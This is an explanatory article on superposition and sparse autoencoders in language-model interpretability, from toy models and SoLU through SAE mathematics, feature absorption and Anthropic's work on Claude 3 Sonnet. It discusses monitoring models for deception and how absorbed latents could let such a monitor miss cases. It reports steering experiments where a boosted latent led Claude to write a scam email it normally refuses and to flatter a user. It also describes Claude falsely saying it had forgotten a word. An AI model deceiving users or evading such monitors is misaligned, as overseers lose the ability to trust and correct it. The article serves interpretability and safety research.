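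### From superposition to a research agenda

*Toy Models of Superposition* turned the hypothesis into an argument about what interpretability researchers should do next:

1. A network represents features as directions in activation space.
2. There are more useful features than neurons.
3. Each feature is active only rarely.
4. A network with these properties does best by storing features in superposition, so most features will not have a neuron to themselves.
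5. Researchers must therefore recover a larger set of directions before they can read the circuits.

The first premise is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", although later researchers questioned that result. Another argument is that a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is stored as a direction. A feature stored in some other way would take several layers to decode.

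The case for the next two premises rested mostly on plausibility. Language models know about people with little public presence. Elhage and colleagues noted that these include several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. If each such person is a feature, there are probably more features than neurons, and nearly all of them are very sparse, though nobody had counted the features in a real model.

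The conclusion mattered to Anthropic because its interpretability team hoped eventually to show that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. The team expected any capable model to have features for deception, since it has to represent the world, but a complete list of features might let researchers show that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. A method that finds one concept at a time cannot support such a claim. Superposition could also make simpler methods unreliable. Researchers might look for manipulation by checking whether a model's activations resemble those on known examples of manipulation, but the resemblance can be accidental when unrelated features overlap.

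The paper described three ways out:

- **Train models without superposition.** Researchers could penalise activity in the hidden layer, for instance, which removes superposition from toy models but increases their error.
- **Find the directions afterwards.** This leaves the model's performance alone, but nobody knows how many directions to look for. For a large model, it could mean factoring a table with millions of neurons on one side and billions of tokens on the other.
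- **Combine the two.** Training could reduce superposition enough to make the remaining directions easier to find.

Outsiders took up these suggestions within months. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the company Conjecture, began trying to find the directions and said the paper's strategy had inspired them. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, worked with Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer of Anthropic on training toy models without superposition. Both groups were pursuing approaches that Anthropic had proposed, which is stronger evidence of influence than a citation.

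### An architecture meant to avoid superposition

Anthropic had already tried the first approach. *Softmax Linear Units*, published three months before the toy-model paper, replaced the non-linear function in a transformer's MLP layers with one called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron a share, with the most active neurons getting the largest shares and all the shares adding up to one. The function then multiplies each neuron's value by its share. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The team hoped this would push the network to give each feature its own neuron.

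SoLU alone made neurons easier to read, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after it, which rescales the activations, restored performance. The team compared these SoLU models with ordinary transformers at five sizes. Some of the paper's authors spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons, without knowing which model it came from. They read passages that strongly activated the neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. The newly readable neurons included one for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and separate ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

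The improvement was much smaller in the largest model (64 layers and about 50 billion parameters), where 42% of neurons were interpretable, against 33% in the ordinary version. SoLU may also have hidden part of the problem. Layer normalisation enlarges a signal that SoLU has shrunk, so features spread over many neurons could still get through. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the normalisation step, its weaker activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests someone reading only the clean neurons would miss many features without knowing it.

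Performance fell when Elhage and colleagues suppressed spread-out signals and recovered when such signals could get through again. They saw this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. They also lost confidence in their measure, which was based on a neuron's strongest activations and so did not show what the neuron did the rest of the time. They later concluded that the measure was probably a poor guide to designing monosemantic models.

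By October 2023 the team had abandoned the approach. Bricken and colleagues report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two. The average losses, in nats, are

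fires for A only: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

fires for A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training will favour it. This advantage depends on the loss function used to train language models, which rewards assigning probability to the right token. With squared error, the advantage can disappear, which may be why Jermyn's group was able to make toy models monosemantic with no apparent loss of performance. Jermyn later joined Anthropic and was one of the main contributors to the 2023 paper.

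The example shows that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, and that removing superposition is not enough to make neurons readable. It does not weaken the case for looking beyond single neurons. Anthropic concentrated on using sparse autoencoders to find directions after training, a method the next section explains.

### Features that are not single directions

One early test supported the premise that features are directions. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A non-linear probe could detect from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes could not, which looked like a counterexample. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. Nanda, who had the same idea independently, found that the model represented each square as "mine" or "theirs"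 instead of black or white, and that a linear probe could detect this. When he edited the activations along these directions, the model played legal moves for the edited board.

This was a risky prediction that came true. The case also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute, because whether a representation is linear depends on the choice of features. When a linear probe fails, a supporter can always reply that the researchers looked for the wrong feature. That reply was right about Othello, but it supports the hypothesis only if someone then finds the right feature.

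Later counterexamples are harder to explain this way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither coordinate means much without the other. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles for sums such as counting days forward from a given weekday, much as the small network in the grokking study added by rotation. The paper revises the superposition hypothesis to include features with several dimensions. It used sparse autoencoders to search for them, so methods built on single directions can still help find features that need more than one.

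*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether models use the whole circle. If the circle represents a continuous quantity, some texts should produce activations between, say, those for Monday and Tuesday. The study took short passages of web text that ended in a weekday, swapped in each of the other six days, and compared the activations. The preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together and did not systematically rotate them into the gaps between days. Seven separate directions may therefore describe the weekdays in ordinary text quite well, even if the circle is useful for arithmetic.

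The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks, which *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained to memorise and repeat sequences. Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units encoded each token's position in the size of its contribution rather than its direction. Larger networks, with 128 units or more, learned separate linear subspaces for the positions. This result refutes the claim that networks always represent features linearly, but it is weak evidence about transformers thousands of times larger. Overall, the evidence supports linear representation as a useful approximation, though some features need more than one dimension.

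### From toy models to language models

The other premises are harder to test, because nobody knows a language model's true features. In the toy networks, the researchers chose the features, made most of them independent, and trained the network only to reproduce them. For real models, even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues worked with a definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They acknowledged that this was slightly circular, and it doesn't help decide whether a feature seen only mixed with others is real.

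They argued that their toy networks matched what was known about real ones. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. But researchers knew this before the theory existed, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. A 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, also cited in the Alignment Forum post, tested trained language models more directly. It found that many neurons in the Pythia models were polysemantic, but that combinations of a few neurons could identify a concept cleanly. Superposition would explain this result, but so would features that merely failed to line up with the neurons.

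It is also unclear how many features a layer could hold. Results from compressed sensing suggest an exponential number if only a fixed number are active at once. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, however, more features mean more of them active together, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that n features need a number of dimensions on the order of

m ≈ n · p · log(1/p)

For features active one time in a thousand, the upper limit is 145 per dimension, give or take a constant factor. Real models may store far fewer.

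*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that a layer could store exponentially many features even if a linear probe must be able to read each one. It also points out that the next layer cannot be reading out every feature separately, because it has a limited number of neurons and each acts as one linear probe. Even a complete list of feature directions would therefore not show how the next layer uses them.

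In 2022 Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over from toy models to real networks, but they were much less sure that the geometry would. The research agenda rested on a stronger assumption, that superposition was common enough in language models to make single neurons the wrong place to start. Cammarata and some of Anthropic's own researchers disputed this assumption in 2026, after the field had spent three years looking for feature directions instead.

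## Sparse autoencoders: recovering concepts from activations

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, researchers must find the features' directions without knowing how many there are or what they mean. To look for them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler neural network. They run a language model on a large amount of text, collect the activations at one point in the model, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation by adding together a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. They hope that the directions the SAE learns are the model's features.

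### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Take an activation x, which is a list of n numbers. The encoder turns x into a list f of latent activations, usually many more than n, and the decoder tries to recover x from f. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

f = ReLU(M(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Training sets the matrices M and D and the constant vectors b and c. Each row of M detects one pattern in the activation, and c determines how strong the pattern must be to turn on the corresponding latent. The ReLU makes each latent either zero (off) or positive (on). Each column dᵢ of D is the direction that latent i adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. Most papers call the latents "features", a name that presupposes they match something in the model.

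Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, a weight the researcher chooses. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The columns of D must have length one. Otherwise, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

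A small case shows what the two terms do. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

Suppose the encoder uses these same directions as its rows, and b and c are zero. For the activation (−3, 4), which is 5d₂, the three rows give −3, 5 and −1.4. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the latents are (0, 5, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (−3, 4) exactly.

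The latents (6, 10, 5) would also rebuild it exactly, since 6d₁ + 10d₂ + 5d₃ = (−3, 4). Both lists have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 5λ for the first and 21λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has a single active latent.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction worse. If only the second latent is on, with value f, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE therefore reconstructs a strength of 5 as 4.5, and it drops any feature weaker than 0.5. A higher λ gives a shorter description of each activation but loses weak features and understates the others.

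Features that occur together cause a different error. The activation (2, 4) is 5d₁ + 5d₂. The encoder above computes 2, 2 and −4.4 from this activation, so it turns on the right two latents, but at 40% of the right strength. An encoder whose rows differ from the decoder's directions can do better. If its first two rows are (1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25), it returns exactly 5 and 5, and it still handles each feature correctly when that feature occurs alone. But it misses d₁ completely when d₁ and d₃ occur together. An encoder with one multiplication and one ReLU can't separate every combination of features, so the method depends on most features being off most of the time.

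### Who had the idea

Neuroscientists worked out the core of the method in the 1990s. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to small edges at particular angles. They guessed that any natural image can be described with a few patterns from a large set. Their algorithm minimised the squared error of the reconstructed image plus a penalty on activity, and one of the three penalties they tried was the absolute value that SAEs now use. They trained it on small patches of ten outdoor photographs, and most of the 192 patterns it learned were edges like the ones these cells prefer. On artificial images built from known parts, it recovered the parts, even overlapping ones. A sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), dealt with having more patterns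 than dimensions, as superposition would later require.

This algorithm had no encoder, so it searched step by step for the best coefficients for each image, which is slow. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through a trained encoder. That idea was also old when researchers first applied it to transformers. Bricken and colleagues cite Subramanian and colleagues, who had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors.

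*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied dictionary learning to a transformer nine months before Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits. The team included Olshausen and Yann LeCun of Facebook. They were dissatisfied with probes, which can only confirm structure that researchers already suspect. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of Google's BERT, using a step-by-step search instead of an encoder. One of their "transformer factors" responded to "left" in the sense of departing. Used alone to decide whether "left" was a verb, it scored 96.5 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, slightly above a version of BERT trained for that task. Other factors responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, to strings of adjectives, and to the opening of a biography.

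Yun's team wanted to visualise a model and did not connect the method to polysemantic neurons. Anthropic's toy-model paper made that connection in September 2022. Three months later, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* showed that a very simple version of the method might be enough to recover features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge generated artificial activations from twice as many features as dimensions and trained SAEs on them. To their surprise, the SAEs recovered the original features, provided λ was neither too high nor too low.

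In the experiment, an SAE could rebuild the activations well and still have the wrong features when λ was too low, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence of success. Because nobody knows the right features in a real model, the team tried three indirect signs of success, but on a small language model none of them looked as it had on the artificial data. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and suspected that too little training was the cause.

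Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) got the method to work on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their team, which Sharkey supervised, came from MATS, Apollo Research, the nonprofit EleutherAI and a group in Bristol. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they used a procedure from OpenAI in which GPT-4 reads passages that activate the latent, writes a description, and uses it to predict how the latent will respond to new text. The latents scored higher than the stream's individual dimensions, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one.

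They also tested whether the latents affected the model's output, using the indirect-object task that Redwood had studied. They changed the name in a sentence by editing the residual stream along a few latents, and needed fewer edits than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Dictionaries trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

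Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity", published on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham's paper, described its method as similar to Conjecture's. It credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was exploring them alongside other approaches. One of Cunningham's coauthors wrote in a forum post that week, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but was unsure how directly Conjecture's post had inspired Anthropic.

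The groups were in contact. Trenton Bricken, who argued for SAEs within Anthropic, had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report. He also reproduced its results on artificial data, according to the June 2023 post *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. But Anthropic had been training similar autoencoders before Conjecture's report came out, so it would probably have arrived at the method anyway. Sharkey estimates that the report saved the field between a few days and four months.

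Anthropic therefore led the way with its toy-model paper, which made dictionary learning an answer to a problem that many people wanted to solve. It then followed outsiders, who chose the particular method, showed that it could work and published the first encouraging results on language models. Anthropic's October paper added much more evidence that latents were interpretable and that the model used them.

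### "Towards Monosemanticity"

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Its MLP had 512 neurons. Because the model had only one layer, each latent's effect on the output was close to linear, so the team could read off which next tokens each latent made more likely.

"Towards Monosemanticity" gives two reasons for choosing SAEs over the more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms its team had tried first. First, SAEs can train on enormous datasets, in this case 8 billion activations. Second, a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use. Recovering a sparse list of features exactly from a shorter list of activations is computationally hard, and a transformer layer certainly doesn't do it. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should recover roughly what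 the model could.

The team trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. It excluded 168 of those latents from the analysis because they never activated in 100 million examples, and another 292 because they activated less than once per million tokens.

One of the latents they examined most closely responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction draws on at least 27 neurons.

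An SAE sees only activations, so a latent could in principle reflect a pattern in the text that the model ignores. Bricken and colleagues therefore intervened on the model in two ways:

- **Removal:** they subtracted the latent's contribution while the model was reading Arabic. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens.
- **Pinning:** they fixed a latent at a high value and let the model write. The text it produced matched their interpretation of the latent.

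These tests are strong evidence about the latents they examined in detail, but the team admits it picked those latents because they were easy to check. To assess typical latents, Jermyn rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, scoring each explanation out of 14 for confidence, specificity and consistency. The examples came from the whole range of activations because the team's earlier SoLU study had looked mainly at the strongest ones. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron represented.

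One rater from the team is weak evidence for such a large claim, but other measurements support it. The team had Claude describe each latent and then judge which tokens the latent would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and also found many interpretable latents, although more than half of the SAE's latents almost never fired.

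It is harder to say how much of the model the dictionary explains. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the MLP, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. These percentages are easy to misread because the remaining loss may come from a very large number of rare features, and because the percentages include everything the SAE reconstructs, even from latents nobody can interpret.

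The paper also compared two transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each latent in one model, the team found the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The team took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model, but did not take a position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

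Bricken and colleagues expected the next stage to need a lot of compute. An SAE with 100 latents for each of a layer's 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. They saw an advantage in this, because much of the agenda would now depend on large-scale engineering, in which the leading labs had experience. That favoured the labs over the smaller groups that had published the method first.

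### How features split as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent in a small dictionary could split into several in a larger one, which they call feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

At first the three base64 latents looked redundant. One preferred letters and another preferred digits, a distinction that helps the model predict the next token. Its tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token cannot be followed by one that begins with a digit. The third latent puzzled the team until they decoded the passages that activated it and found ordinary text. A probe would have missed this feature, because nobody had thought to look for it.

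Other cases of splitting were less welcome. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Perhaps the model represents "the" in physics as a unit because that lets it predict the next word more sharply. Or it may represent "the" and physics separately, and the sparsity penalty may have pushed the SAE to merge them. Bricken and colleagues thought the first explanation was at least partly right. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set.

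### Dictionaries that disagree

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey and Nanda, tested that conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They asked whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler units).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by training eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Adding a latent that only repeats information the smaller SAE already has makes the reconstruction worse, because that information is counted twice. Many latents did this, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely rather than just representing it more coarsely.

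Larger dictionaries have a different fault, which is that their latents can be combinations of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training further SAEs on the decoder directions of existing ones. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts resembled latents from smaller dictionaries.

The loss function explains why an SAE would learn such combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along directions u and v, at right angles and of length one, and both are active with strength 1. An SAE can rebuild a blue square in two ways:

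separate latents: 1 × u + 1 × v, with a penalty of 2λ

one merged latent: √2 × (u + v)/√2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ

An SAE can reconstruct a blue square exactly with two latents, one for blue and one for square, or with a single merged latent, but the merged latent has a lower sparsity penalty. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE needs only six latents to represent every coloured shape. If it has nine, it can lower its loss by learning one for each combination, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

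A larger dictionary adds features that smaller ones missed, but also merges features that smaller ones kept separate. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a definitive list of features, and that the choice of size is subjective. They leave open whether such a list exists.

### Absorption

The same arithmetic causes a problem that is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied latents that seem to detect the first letter of a word. In an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most tokens that begin with S, and anyone who read a sample of its activations would label it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word.

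A separate latent for "short" fires instead. Its direction contains only a small "starts with S" component, but it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent normally does, so it supplies about as much of that component. When the researchers removed this latent's contribution, the model's preference for the right letter fell sharply. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that a reader would not associate with spelling.

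Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to features that form a hierarchy. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. An SAE can represent the word with both an S latent and a "short" latent, but building the letter into the "short" latent and turning the S latent off lowers the penalty, just as merging "blue" and "square" does. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not fire when the specific one was active. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

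In ordinary splitting, a latent for words starting with L might split into one for capital L and one for small l, and a researcher can find both and use them together. In absorption, the general latent keeps its plausible label but fails to fire on some of the words it should cover, and nobody has listed these exceptions. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. Bricken and colleagues had seen similar gaps in 2023, when their Arabic latent failed to fire on the prefix "al-" and another Arabic latent fired instead.

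These gaps matter for the use Anthropic originally had in mind. A safety team monitoring a deception latent would want it to fire whenever the model represented deception. If a more specific latent had absorbed some of those cases, the team would miss them, and examples of the deception latent firing correctly would not reveal the gap.

### SAEs on random networks

If latents are units that a model has learned, SAEs should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained and randomised Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026). They randomised the weights in several ways, trained SAEs on the resulting models' activations, and scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used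 it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage had activated that latent.

In many settings, SAEs on random transformers scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones, especially in the larger models. The researchers checked that the test could detect failure by replacing each token's starting vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, which lowered the scores nearly to chance.

A random network can perform this well because its input already has structure. Each word is rare, and even a random transformer gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn latents for single words. These latents are easy to explain, but researchers can't use them to learn what training produced. Latents from the random models mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected for more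 abstract concepts. The standard scores did not reflect this difference.

Anthropic's 2023 paper included a similar control, with different results. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many single-word latents, but could make little sense of the rest. The studies are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random models when the models were small.

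Heap and colleagues' result undermines one type of evidence, the average score for how well a description predicts a latent's activity. Cunningham's comparison with other methods relied partly on such scores. That comparison still shows that SAE latents are easier to describe than the alternatives, but not that they capture anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and their result does not affect the experiments in which researchers changed a latent and observed a sensible change in the model's output.

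### Useful without being the true units

Few researchers now defend the strong claim that SAEs recover a model's own set of features. Sharkey, who helped introduce the method, wrote in a later comment on the Conjecture report that SAEs find directions that are easy to separate, which are not necessarily the ones the network uses. The more common defence, which Leask and colleagues make themselves, is that latents can be useful anyway. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

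The strength of the defence depends on the task. For exploring a model, latents don't need to be complete or atomic. Anthropic's team found a latent for text hidden in base64, which they had not thought to look for, and they could then check it by decoding the passages. If the latent had been misleading, they would have lost some time. Showing that a model is not deceiving its users requires much more, because a single feature that the dictionary missed or absorbed could make the conclusion false.

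Many tasks fall between these two, such as detecting harmful requests or changing how a model behaves. For these tasks, how well a latent works compared with other methods matters more than whether it is one of the model's true units.

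## From a one-layer model to production models

The early SAE results came from a one-layer transformer and two small open models. SAEs could help with safety only if they also worked on deployed models at a cost companies would accept, and if their latents included safety-relevant concepts such as deception. A larger model presumably represents more concepts and so needs a larger dictionary, and nobody knew how fast the cost would grow.

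### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The SAEs have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all three read the residual stream halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract concepts. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so an SAE for it takes less compute to train. The stream also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if the model builds a single feature across several of them, a problem the team calls cross-layer superposition.

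The SAEs had the same basic design as in 2023, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Before the largest run, the team trained SAEs of many sizes for different lengths of time. The lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law with compute, which helped them choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent SAE.

Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working latents, roughly four times as many as the middle one, although it was eight times bigger.

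One of these latents fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic put a version of Claude with this change online for a day.

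The researchers tested a latent for errors in computer code more thoroughly. It fired when a programmer misspelled a variable as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same typo appeared in walking directions. It also fired on division by zero and other mistakes unrelated to spelling. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. The label "code error" therefore fits both the inputs that activate the latent and its effect on Claude's predictions.

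Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples for having straightforward interpretations, so they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text, and the latents scored significantly higher. These scores are evidence that latents are easy to describe, but Heap and colleagues' work on random networks implies that they are not evidence that Claude uses them. The latents also did not simply duplicate neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3.

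When the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly, the text was almost always about the bridge. But the team could not rigorously measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, so absorption would go unnoticed.

### Latents related to safety

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so the team searched for specific concepts. Usually they wrote a few prompts about a concept and a few similar prompts that weren't about it, then kept the latents that fired only on the first group. They found latents for security flaws, backdoors in code, flattery, manipulation, secrecy, hiding one's strength, scam emails and biological weapons.

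Many of these latents changed Claude's behaviour in the expected way. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send money, but wrote one when the researchers turned up the scam-email latent. When they set the flattery latent to five times its maximum, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses".

In another test, the researchers told Claude to forget a word. A transformer cannot erase a word from its own context, but Claude usually replied that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the team set this latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This result is one of the paper's better arguments for SAEs, because a researcher looking for dishonesty probably would not have thought to train a probe for internal conflict.

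The team warned against reading much into such latents. Claude's training text includes many stories about liars and killer robots, so the model needs to represent them whether or not it would act like them. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, for example, latents for ghosts, robots and AI that escapes human control were among the most active. A model could use the last of these simply to explain that it is harmless. Templeton and colleagues say they did not show that any latent was useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

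For a few concepts, they also compared the latents with a simpler method, which subtracted Claude's activations on unrelated prompts from its activations on prompts about the concept. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and most of them failed to steer the model as intended. But they built each direction from the same handful of examples they had used to find the latent. Researchers normally give a probe far more data, and the team left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

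### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For a dictionary with 12 million working latents, that frequency is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

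The SAE may still capture a concept that lacks its own latent. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City, but someone searching for a single latent for the city would not find one.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in all layers with existing methods would take much more compute than training Claude had. The methods were therefore practical for exploring a commercial model, but not for compiling the complete inventory that Anthropic had called for in its 2022 safety argument. The team also lacked a direct measure of success. Training minimised a mixture of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and nobody knew which balance of the two gave the most accurate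 account of the model.

### Better ways to make latents sparse

The L1 penalty shrinks the activation of every active latent in an SAE, as the example in the previous section showed. Templeton and colleagues believed this shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. Between April and July 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three designs that address it.

DeepMind's Gated SAE separates two steps that a ReLU combines. One part of the encoder determines whether a latent is on, and another estimates how strongly it is active. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer pushes the strengths down.

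OpenAI's team removed the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an activation function called TopK, from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. It keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(M(x − b))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The researcher sets the number of active latents directly, instead of adjusting λ and seeing how many are active. In OpenAI's tests, TopK gave better reconstructions than the ReLU at the same sparsity and did about as well as the Gated design. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated its context.

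DeepMind's next design, JumpReLU, lets that number vary. Each latent has its own threshold θ, which the SAE learns in training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a latent's encoder gives 5 when its concept is present and, because of interference from other features, 0.4 when it is absent. A ReLU lets both values through. Lowering the constant c by 0.4 reduces the false signal to 0 but also reduces the true one to 4.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 changes the 0.4 to 0 and leaves the 5 as it is.

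The loss, which *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes out in full, penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

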